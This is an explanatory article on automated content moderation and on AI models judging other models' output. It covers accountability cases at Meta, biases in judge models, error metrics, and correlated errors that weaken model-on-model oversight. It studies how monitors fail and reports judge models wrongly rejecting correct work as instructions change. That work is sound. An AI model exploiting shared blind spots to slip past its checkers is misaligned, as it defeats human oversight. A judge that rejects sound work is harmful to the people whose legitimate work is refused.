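# Automated evaluation and moderation by AI, and human accountability for the decisions

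## What it means for a person to answer for a decision made by a model

Automated evaluation is the use of AI models to score, test or filter the output of other AI models. Automated moderation is the removal, restriction or approval of posts and accounts by software, without a person deciding the case first. The first practice developed in AI laboratories and the second on social platforms, but they work in much the same way. A model produces a verdict, the verdict takes effect, and people get involved later, if at all. Accountability for such a verdict means that an identifiable person or body must explain it to someone entitled to ask, and can face consequences for it.

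### A removed video

In the autumn of 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of people lying dead or injured in a yard outside Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, apparently filmed soon after a strike. According to Meta's *Al-Shifa Hospital* case page, the caption tagged human rights groups and news organisations. Meta, which owns Instagram, runs classifiers over such posts. A classifier is a model that scores an item for one category, here violent and graphic content, and acts when the score passes a threshold. The video's score passed the threshold, and the software removed it.

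The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal as well. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up and funds to review its content decisions, said the software rejected the appeal because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. The user then appealed to the Board. Meta looked at the removal again only after the Board selected the case, then called it an error and restored the video behind a warning screen.

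On the day of the removal, nobody could have explained why this particular video had to go, because nobody had formed a view of it. Engineers could have described how they trained the classifier, and whoever set the threshold could have defended it. Meta had lowered the threshold for graphic content after the October 7 attacks, which the Oversight Board found may have made the error more likely. Meta's staff could have reversed the decision, but nothing prompted them to. The user bore the consequences, as did anyone who would have watched the video. The appeal didn't change this, because Meta then justified the removal with the same kind of score that had caused it. The Board's involvement did change things. Meta had to give reasons, someone at the company reversed the decision, and the Board published a finding against it.

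A similar post might now pass through more models. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) reports Meta's statement that language models give "a second opinion" on content already flagged for removal. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that such models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026. So a classifier may score the post, a language model may check it before it is removed, and another model may handle the appeal. A language model can write out a reason, not just give a score, and it may well catch the classifier's mistake. But adding one doesn't give the user a person to question about that reason.

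### Actor and forum

The most useful definition of accountability here comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about the European Union, Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to test whether an official or agency was accountable at all. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for instance, can expose a failure and leave the penalty to parliament. But Bovens argues that if no consequence is possible, the actor is only providing information.

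A court can compel a company to answer for a model's decisions, but the answer may not account for what the model did. In a dispute over Brazil's October 2026 election, President Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta was favouring an opponent and restricting the sharing of some of Lula's posts. Meta blamed technical errors. Wallace reports that the court ordered equal treatment under threat of a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day, found the company's first answer insufficient, and gave it 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate. Meta's filing listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' ad accounts. The case has every element of Bovens's definition, including a forum that can impose penalties. Even so, the electoral prosecutor's office told the court that Meta had not fully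 complied, including with a requirement to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate.

Most users have no such forum. Camille Hanson, who with her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Meta's platforms, appealed against the deletion of her accounts in March 2026. The reply, which Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, quotes, was that "You cannot request another review of this decision." (Meta says that its older tools made this ban, and that its newer ones err less often than people do.)

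Accountability requires more than transparency. Transparency gives a forum information it can use, but Bovens points out that it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. For example, a platform could publish its removal statistics every quarter without having to justify any individual removal to anyone.

Finding the cause of a decision does not settle who must answer for it. A Cambridge University Press *Introduction* to the subject quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who lists assigning causality as one task among several, along with applying standards to the conduct and being able to sanction it. The classifier's score caused the Al-Shifa removal, but a classifier cannot appear before a court or pay a fine, and the actors in Bovens's account are people and organisations. Different people wrote the rule, labelled the training examples, built the model and chose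 the threshold, and some of them may have left. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands". At Meta, for example, an employee told the Guardian of trying to contact certain teams about an issue and finding that the company had disbanded them, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. A forum can hold the whole company to account instead, as courts often do, but this settles only who pays and does not identify a person who knows what happened.

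Human review does not guarantee a correct decision either. In the emoji cases, two posts from May 2025 used monkey emojis to demean Black people. Classifiers detected both and took no action. Users reported the posts, then appealed, and human reviewers upheld the decision to leave them up. Meta later traced part of the problem to a fault that had sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. The Oversight Board thought both posts were clear violations. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, conclude that moderation needs independent oversight whether people or machines carry it out, which seems right.

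### Three jobs for a person

"Human oversight" can mean at least three different jobs, and a person who holds one may be unable to do the others.

An approver decides every case, with the model's verdict as advice. Because the approver made the decision, they can in principle explain it, but the value of that explanation depends on their working conditions. Wagner and colleagues (2025) ask what options, data and time the person has, and how much liability the choice carries. Without good answers to these questions, the approval is a rubber stamp. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even against the evidence in front of them, also makes rubber-stamping more likely.

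A human supervisor watches a system that makes decisions by itself, and can step in. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, examined this role in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the human supervisor needs the authority to override a decision without fear of repercussions, and enough information to evaluate it. The summary also lists myths that the EDPS set out to correct. One is that human supervision makes a decision non-automated. Another is that systems reliably hand over to a person in unusual situations, when most cannot assess their own limits well enough to do so. This matters a great deal where human supervisors see only the cases that the system passes to them, because they never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

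A rule-setter writes the policy, picks the thresholds, decides what the system must escalate, and has the results audited. In an audit, someone who did not make the decisions checks whether they were correct and followed the rules. Emre Kazim, whose company Holistic AI works in AI governance, argues for this arrangement in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026). In his account, one AI system watches another under constraints that people define, and accountability "moves up the stack" to those who designed the whole system. The argument has some merit, because a person who sets a threshold affects far more posts than a person who reviews them one at a time. But writing rules is what Bovens would call control, and control becomes accountability only when the rule-setter must justify the rules to a forum that can do something about them. The rule-setter can also explain a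 policy without knowing anything about the video removed under it.

Companies combine human oversight of the system with human involvement in individual decisions. Meta (2026) promised that experts would design, train, oversee and evaluate its new enforcement systems, and that people would keep "a key role" in the gravest decisions, such as appeals of account disablement. In its checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) recommends matching oversight to the risk, making it more robust and formal where a decision could seriously affect people's rights. Discussing that checklist, the law firm DLA Piper warns that a document may put a person "in the loop" while the actual workflow gives that person little time or information.

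### Why models do the judging

In an AI laboratory, a judge model scores, ranks or accepts the output of another model, called the evaluated model. A developer may ask a new model many thousands of questions and have a judge model mark the answers or choose the better of two. Before release, judge models check test transcripts for signs of dangerous or dishonest behaviour. After release, an output filter, often a classifier, can block an answer before the user sees it.

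Content judged on a social platform belongs to a person, who may complain. A complaint led to the Al-Shifa video being restored. When a model's answer is graded wrongly, there is no owner to protest, so errors in model evaluation can go unnoticed until someone looks for them.

Automated moderation is older than the current AI models. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which finds copies of known child abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints. Classifiers, which can judge material no one has seen before, spread quickly after 2017, according to *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025). The 2020 pandemic then abruptly cut the human workforce. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked platforms at the time to treat the extra automation as temporary, but six years later it describes AI moderation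 as permanent.

The most obvious reason to automate these decisions is volume. If a platform flagged a million posts a day and a reviewer spent thirty seconds on each, the work would fill more than a thousand eight-hour shifts daily, not counting appeals. Those shifts cost money, and Meta says it will rely less on outside vendors as its new systems arrive. A laboratory that wants to retest a model after every change has the same problem. Speed also matters, since a scam does its damage within hours, and so does language coverage. Meta says its newer systems work in the languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages previously.

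Models can also detect problems that a reviewer would miss. Meta describes an account that was opened from a new location, then had its password changed and its profile edited. Each change on its own would look harmless to a reviewer, but together they pointed to a theft, which the system stopped. Meta also reports that early tests found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta is reporting on its own product, but nothing in these figures is implausible.

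The strongest moral reason to automate moderation is to protect the reviewers. The EFF, which is critical of automated removal, says the main benefit is that software can spare people from viewing horrific material, often for little pay and with devastating effects on their mental health. It adds, as enthusiasts tend not to, that the people who train the models face a similar problem. Automation therefore moves some of the harm from reviewers to the people who label training data.

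### Counting the errors

A false positive is an acceptable item that the system flags or removes, like the Al-Shifa video. A false negative is a violating or faulty item that it lets through, like the emoji posts. Suppose that a classifier screens 10,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules:

| | Classifier flags | Classifier lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 60 | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
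| Acceptable posts | 60 (false positives) | 9,840 | 9,900 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged items that deserved the flag, is 60 of 120, or 50%. Recall, the share of all violating items that the system flags, is 60 of 100, or 60%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 9,900 of 10,000, or 99%. A classifier that never flagged anything would also be 99% accurate. Kayyali warns that a platform could tell a lawmaker its classifier is "99% accurate" and mean any of these measures. The same table applies to a judge model, with faulty answers in place of violating posts.

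Lowering the confidence threshold, as Meta did in October 2023, catches more violations but usually also takes down more acceptable posts. Some platforms therefore use two thresholds for hate speech, removing a post automatically only when confidence is very high and sending less certain cases to a reviewer.

Missed violations are also harder to audit than wrongly flagged posts. A person can estimate precision by checking some of the 120 flagged posts, but estimating recall requires searching the 9,880 unflagged ones, where a random sample of 500 would turn up about two violations. That is a lot of reading for two data points, and the obvious way to save effort is to have another model do it.

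### When the checker is also a model

Suppose an auditor opens the file on a removed post. It holds a classifier's score, a language model's paragraph on why the post breaks the rule, and an appeal model's paragraph that agrees. The file would look the same whether the models were right or had all misread the post's Arabic caption. The auditor is reading one model's account of another, and the models' agreement is evidence that they are right only to the extent that they would have made different mistakes.

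*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* (2026), an essay on a forum hosted by the European Commission, warns: "Everyone has a paper trail. Nobody has ground truth." It argues that the monitor and the system it monitors are often the same underlying model with different instructions, or models trained on overlapping data, so a weakness in one is likely to recur in the other. But the essay does not measure how often the two fail together, and it overreaches when it concludes from one law firm's court filings, which contained invented citations, that no human review can work. In SiliconANGLE, Kazim proposes keeping the governing system independent of the governed one, with every action logged and reversible. This would meet the objection if the systems were truly independent, which has to be measured and cannot be inferred from an organisation chart. Logging alone does not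 meet it, because a log of the models' outputs is not independent evidence that those outputs are correct.

It helps if a person goes back to the item, applies the rule before reading any model's reasons, and then compares the two decisions. Nobody can do this for a million posts a day, so someone has to choose a good sample. In October 2026 the Oversight Board was still asking the public how best to test and audit language-model moderation, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The evidence also has to be kept until the audit. When the Board asked about the Irish emoji comment, Meta could not confirm whether it had notified the user, because its retention policies do not extend past 30 days.

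## How a model judges other models' output and where its verdicts go wrong

To have one model judge another's output, software sends the judge model a prompt and extracts a verdict from the reply. Suppose a developer wants to check a chatbot's answer to a customer who asked about a refund for a cancelled concert. The prompt contains the customer's question, the chatbot's answer and instructions, often with a rubric that lists what a good answer has to do, such as give the deadline for a claim. Sometimes it includes a reference answer that a person or another model wrote beforehand. The prompt also sets the form of the verdict, such as a score from 1 to 10, a choice between this answer and a rival one, or a decision to accept or reject the answer.

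*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that established the method, noted that pairwise comparisons multiply quickly as models are added (ten models need 45 comparisons per question). Scoring each answer separately requires fewer judgements, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may drift if the developer changes the judge model. Giving the judge a reference answer helps most when the question has a right answer. When GPT-4 graded wrong solutions to maths problems, it accepted 14 of 20 without a reference and 3 of 20 with one. It could often solve the same problems when asked separately, but the wrong solutions it was grading misled it.

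The software then searches the judge model's reply for a letter, a number or a labelled field. If it finds none, someone has to decide whether to drop the case or ask again. Some researchers instead use the probabilities the model gave to "A" and to "B", which show when its preference was narrow.

In the basic procedure, the judge model has only the prompt and what it learned in training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is a problem when the evaluated model takes actions as well as writing text. If the evaluated model reports that it saved a file, a judge model that only reads the report can't tell whether the file exists. Some newer judge models can open the file, run the code or look up a source before they decide. The survey found uneven gains from this, although the benchmarks it used mostly test preferences between answers and may not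 reward checking.

### Agreement with people

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and collected answers from six chatbots. One question asked for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite with every sentence starting with A. The researchers had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare the answers in pairs, and had GPT-4 do the same. GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

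Those figures exclude ties, and the study counted a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its choice after the two answers swapped places. Excluding ties left only 859 of 1,343 votes in the comparison of GPT-4 with people. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. So with or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but the well-known "over 80%" applies only to cases in which both sides had a clear preference.

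Three years later, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on the same MT-Bench questions. With ties excluded, agreement with the human labels still ran from 79% to 85%. But on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, GPT-4o matched the label 67% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 96%. MT-Bench can't show this progress, probably because its human labels record preferences on which people differ.

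Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. No judge model scored above 0.51 on MT-Bench. They attribute the gap between kappa and the agreement percentages to chance agreement, but the percentages exclude ties and kappa seems to include them, so close cases probably account for some of the gap.

### Order, length, authorship and wording

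A judge model that compares two answers may favour one because of its position in the prompt. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave judge models pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 picked the same answer both times in 65% of cases, and the first version of Claude did so in only 24%.

The likely explanation is that position sways the verdict when the judge model has little else to go on. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested this with summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, trimmed to similar lengths. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge model and the layout. The models usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article could change which position won. The pairs with reversed verdicts were barely more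 alike than the others, which fits the explanation less well. Zarei and colleagues answer that nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases, which is plausible but leaves the explanation unproved.

Order bias has shrunk in some newer models. On MT-Bench, an unbiased judge model would pick the first answer about half the time. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 deviated from that rate by 0.4 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8, and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19. They switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so results may differ in normal use. A small average can also hide reversals in both directions that cancel out.

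A good result on one task does not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4 points on MT-Bench. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the order of the summaries affected the model's verdict on 908 pairs, and in 794 of these it picked whichever summary came second both times. The usual remedy, which doubles the cost, is to run every comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

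A model judge may favor a longer answer because it looks more thorough. Longer answers often are more thorough, so this bias is hard to isolate. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judge models, and concluded that the bias had largely disappeared.

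That conclusion may be too broad. In the Guardian experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons before trimming and 57% afterwards. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b as judges, so the difference between the studies' results must come from the task or the method of measurement. Some of the longer summaries' wins may also be deserved, because a longer summary can cover more of the article.

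Early tests suggested that judge models favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, though Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to confirm a bias. Such a bias is hard to confirm partly because a model may pick its own wrong answer when it simply can't tell that the answer is wrong.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated a judge model's preference for its own answers from its uncertainty about which answer is right. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and measured how readily it voted for its own wrong answer. Then they substituted another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge voted for that answer just as readily, its vote did not depend on who wrote the answer. On average, uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier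 methods had measured, mostly in older models.

Newer models give similar results, but labels saying who produced the work can change their scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, and then to score one another's choices. The models wrote no prose, so there was no style to recognise. Their preference for their own choices disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two models that put more than four-fifths of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. But scores were about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called a set "your own selection" than when it credited another language model, whether or not the label was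 true. A developer can avoid this effect by not telling the judge which model produced the work, but that does not remove a preference for models of the same family, the subject of *Who Judges Matters* (2026).

Small changes to a judge model's instructions can alter its verdicts in ways that are hard to predict. When Zarei and colleagues let DeepSeek-V3.1 call two summaries equal, it did so for one pair in 1,200, yet the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the summaries rose from 53% to 70%.

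Presentation can also bias the newest models' verdicts. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed source titles or citation markers, so the right verdict was a tie. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the citations 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%.

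Firmly telling the judge models to ignore citations stopped them from favoring answers that displayed citations, but they then declared ties when one answer was better. They still identified plainly wrong answers, so a test with only right and wrong answers would have missed this problem. Having one call strip the citation formatting and a second call judge what remained worked better. Of the four biases, the bias toward citations shows the least sign of improvement.

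### Sensitivity and threshold

A judge model that accepts or rejects answers can go wrong in two ways, and a single accuracy figure mixes them up. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates them. Let H be the hit rate, the share of faulty answers that the judge model rejects (this is the same as recall). Let F be the false-alarm rate, the share of sound answers that it rejects. Then:

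Sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

Decision threshold = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the center of the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28.

Both formulas follow from supposing that the judge model gives each answer a suspicion score. The scores of sound answers form one bell curve, those of faulty answers form another centred on a higher score, and the model rejects every answer above a cut-off. If the curves are equally wide, z(H) is the distance from the cut-off to the peak of the faulty curve, and z(F) is the distance from the cut-off to the peak of the sound curve. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels the cut-off and leaves the distance between the peaks, which measures how well the model tells faulty answers from sound ones. The second formula gives the position of the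 cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks, and a negative value means that the model rejects readily.

Suppose a developer tests a judge model on 100 faulty and 100 sound answers, then rewrites the instructions and tests it again:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers rejected | 70 | 90 |
| Sound answers rejected | 10 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 1.81 | 1.81 |
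| Decision threshold | +0.38 | −0.38 |

The new instructions don't change the model's accuracy on the balanced test or its ability to tell sound answers from faulty ones, but they make it reject three times as many sound answers. This would lower accuracy in everyday use, where most answers are sound. If only 5 answers in 100 were faulty, accuracy would fall from 89% to 71%, a drop that wouldn't show up on the balanced test.

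### Judges that reject good work

AI agents often submit their results with a record of their procedure, such as which sources they checked and which requirements they verified. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested in September 2026 whether a confident record leads the judge model to accept bad work, and they found a different problem.

One experiment used 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews. In each task, a user asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, and an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met them all or failed exactly one. The judge model received the candidate restaurants, the reviews and the recommendation, and had to accept or reject the recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, the reviews always included the one that revealed the error.

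For a given recommendation, the researchers varied only the record of procedure and whether the reviews named the restaurant they described. The four options for the record were no record, a short summary, a detailed walkthrough, and a version with an added claim that the requirement at issue had been verified. Five judge models produced 4,551 usable verdicts.

The records did not make the judge models gullible. They rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail, and 98% of those rejections named the requirement that the restaurant actually broke. What rose was the share of good recommendations that they rejected. Three of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and these changed the most:

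| Good recommendations wrongly rejected | Unnamed reviews: no record → fullest record | Named reviews: no record → fullest record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed much less. With unnamed reviews, Opus 4.6 rose from 22% to 30% and Opus 4.7 from 26% to 37%, and neither trend was statistically distinguishable from zero.

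Across all five models with unnamed reviews, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Sensitivity held roughly steady, at 2.4 without a record and 2.7 with the fullest, while the threshold moved from −0.94 to −1.58. The models had become more likely to report errors but no worse at distinguishing them from correct work. The sensitivity figures call for some caution because the hit rate was so close to 100% that a change would be hard to detect. The evidence was also always in view, so the results don't show how the models handle well-hidden errors.

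When reviews didn't name the restaurant, about 60% of the reasons the judge model gave for wrong rejections were that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated that reason. In many of the remaining rejections, the judge model treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed it. A longer record has more claims to confirm, which may be why it leads to more rejections.

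Judge models that review code also tend to reject correct work, although people usually worry that they will be too lenient. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, March 2026) tested five models on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. The models had to judge whether each solution met the written requirement without running it. When asked only for a yes or no, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of the correct solutions in HumanEval, one of the three task collections. That rose to 59% when it also had to explain its verdict, and to 73% when it had to explain its verdict and propose a fix.

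With the stricter prompts, the number of buggy HumanEval solutions that GPT-4o accepted fell from four to none. For the first two prompts, the formulas (with a standard correction for rates of exactly 0 or 100%) give sensitivities of about 2.6 and 2.5, and thresholds of about −0.6 and −1.5. So asking for an explanation mainly made the model more likely to reject solutions, rather than more careful.

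The effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 26% to 36% across the three prompts, while Mistral Small became slightly more lenient on HumanEval when the prompt required an explanation. All five models are well behind the current best, and newer ones may do better. But anyone who writes a judge model's instructions will still face the trade-off, and the right balance depends on whether missing a bug is worse than spending an hour investigating a false one.

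The written explanations were a poor guide to whether a rejection was justified. Nearly half of the explanations for wrong rejections described a supposed flaw in the program's logic, often without an example that would make the program fail. Another 14% cited a violation of a requirement that was not in the task.

### Reading only the score

A good judge model's scores can put several models in the right order but still be misleading about how far apart they are. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), business experts graded six models' answers to 413 management problems, and DeepSeek V4-Pro then graded the same answers. The judge model ranked the six exactly as the experts did, and its rankings agreed with individual experts' rankings more closely than the experts' agreed with each other.

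But on a five-point scale, the experts' scores for the best and worst models differed by 1.1 points, while the judge model's differed by 1.8. It overrated the strongest model and underrated the weakest. A person could rely on its ranking to choose between the six models, but its scores would be too harsh for deciding whether the cheapest was good enough.

A judge model can give the same score repeatedly and still be wrong. When Norman and colleagues ran Qwen 3 8B several times on the same items, it scored 0.992 for self-consistency, where 1 is perfect, but it also had the strongest order bias of the 21 models.

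Reading the judge model's reasons as well as its score carries a different risk, that of automation bias. When participants in the 2023 study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgement. The participants called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that the model can help people judge better. They may be right, but automation bias would produce the same result, and the figures don't show which explanation is correct.

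How informative a single verdict is depends on the model's threshold, which a reader can't infer from the verdict alone. With unnamed reviews and the fullest record, Qwen3-Next-80B rejected all the bad recommendations and 96% of the good ones. If half the recommendations were bad, a rejected one would have a 51% chance of being bad, but an acceptance would be strong evidence that the recommendation was good. The model's stated confidence wouldn't have helped identify the wrong rejections, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected good work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it.

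## Why models that check each other miss the same errors

A second judge model can catch faults that the first one misses, but it catches fewer of them when the two models tend to miss the same faults. Suppose that each model misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. That figure rises to 5.5% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

To derive these figures, score each fault 1 when a checker misses it and 0 when the checker catches it. A checker's average score is then its miss rate, p₁ or p₂. Multiply the two checkers' scores for each fault, and the product is 1 only when both miss it, so the average product is the share of faults that both miss. The covariance of the scores is that share minus p₁p₂, and their correlation, r, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a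 standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

Share missed by both = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults, each standard deviation is 0.3, so with a correlation of 0.5 the share of faults both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to separate the overlap that error rates alone would produce from what correlation adds. Here correlation adds 4.5 of the 5.5 percentage points. Out of 1,000 faults, the first checker misses 100, and the second catches only 45 of those instead of the 90 expected from its miss rate.

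### Measuring how alike two models' mistakes are

The same 1,000 faults can be laid out in a table:

| | Checker B catches | Checker B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A catches | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Checker A misses | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The checkers agree on 910 faults, which sounds like a lot, but two accurate checkers agree often by chance. Error consistency, a measure that researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

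k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their observed agreement is 0.91. Independent checkers with these miss rates would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the faults and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so expected agreement is 0.82. That gives k = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Here k equals the correlation because the two miss rates are equal.

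Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two weaknesses in error consistency as a measure. If the right answer is A and two models answer B and C, it counts them as agreeing because both are wrong. It also uses only each model's top answer, so two models that give an option probabilities of 51% and 49% may count as disagreeing even though those probabilities are nearly identical.

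Their own measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), keeps the formula but redefines the two quantities in it. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. For each question, this is calculated by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the results. Observed agreement is the average over all questions.

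For expected agreement, let a and b be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and n the number of options. Independent models would both pick the correct option with probability ab. They would both be wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and if they spread their wrong answers evenly, they would then coincide one time in n − 1:

Expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(n − 1)

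With ten options and a = b = 0.7, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50. If the observed agreement were 0.60, CAPA would be (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.2. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more often than independent models with the same accuracy would.

### Judge models and the models they resemble

Goel's team used CAPA to test whether it's enough to pick a judge model other than the one being evaluated. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard problems in 14 subjects, in both multiple-choice and free-answer form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each model was and how closely its answers resembled each judge model's. Nine judge models then marked the free answers right or wrong without a reference answer.

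Judge models accepted more answers from models that resembled them more closely, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice form of the questions (51% against 41%).

Part of that correlation reflects accuracy, since good models tend to resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the nine correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all were statistically significant. The lowest was for Llama 3.3 70B, and the highest were for Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models.

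Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler possible explanation is that the judge model accepts a falsehood because it has learned the same one as the evaluated model. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because the researchers measured correlations and did not vary how similar the models were.

The researchers also compared each of 130 models from a public leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

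The nine judge models all date from 2024 and come from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families. A newer study gives the judging result some support. According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, Kuai and colleagues found in 2026 that the more closely a judge model's behaviour was tied to an evaluated model's, the more the judge over-endorsed that model's output. Most of the other 2026 studies measure shared error, meaning that models make mistakes on the same item more often than chance would produce.

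### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Pairs from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed on errors more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, which supports the trend in the 130-model comparison.

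Some wrong options are more plausible than others, to people as well as to models, so two models may choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict even if they work differently. But a second model that favors the same wrong answer will miss the error, whatever makes that answer plausible.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even closer agreement in newer models. It tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored alone.

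The weak models among the 15 can't explain the result, though the worst scored 0.577. The average score was about 0.75, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time. A few of the hardest questions were unfair, for instance because they depended on a document missing from the prompt, and these will have raised the overlap a little.

Manrique and colleagues also report that the models clustered by capability, not by developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison uses raw agreement, and two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the result may not replicate the 2025 trend, although it resembles it.

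### Panels of judge models

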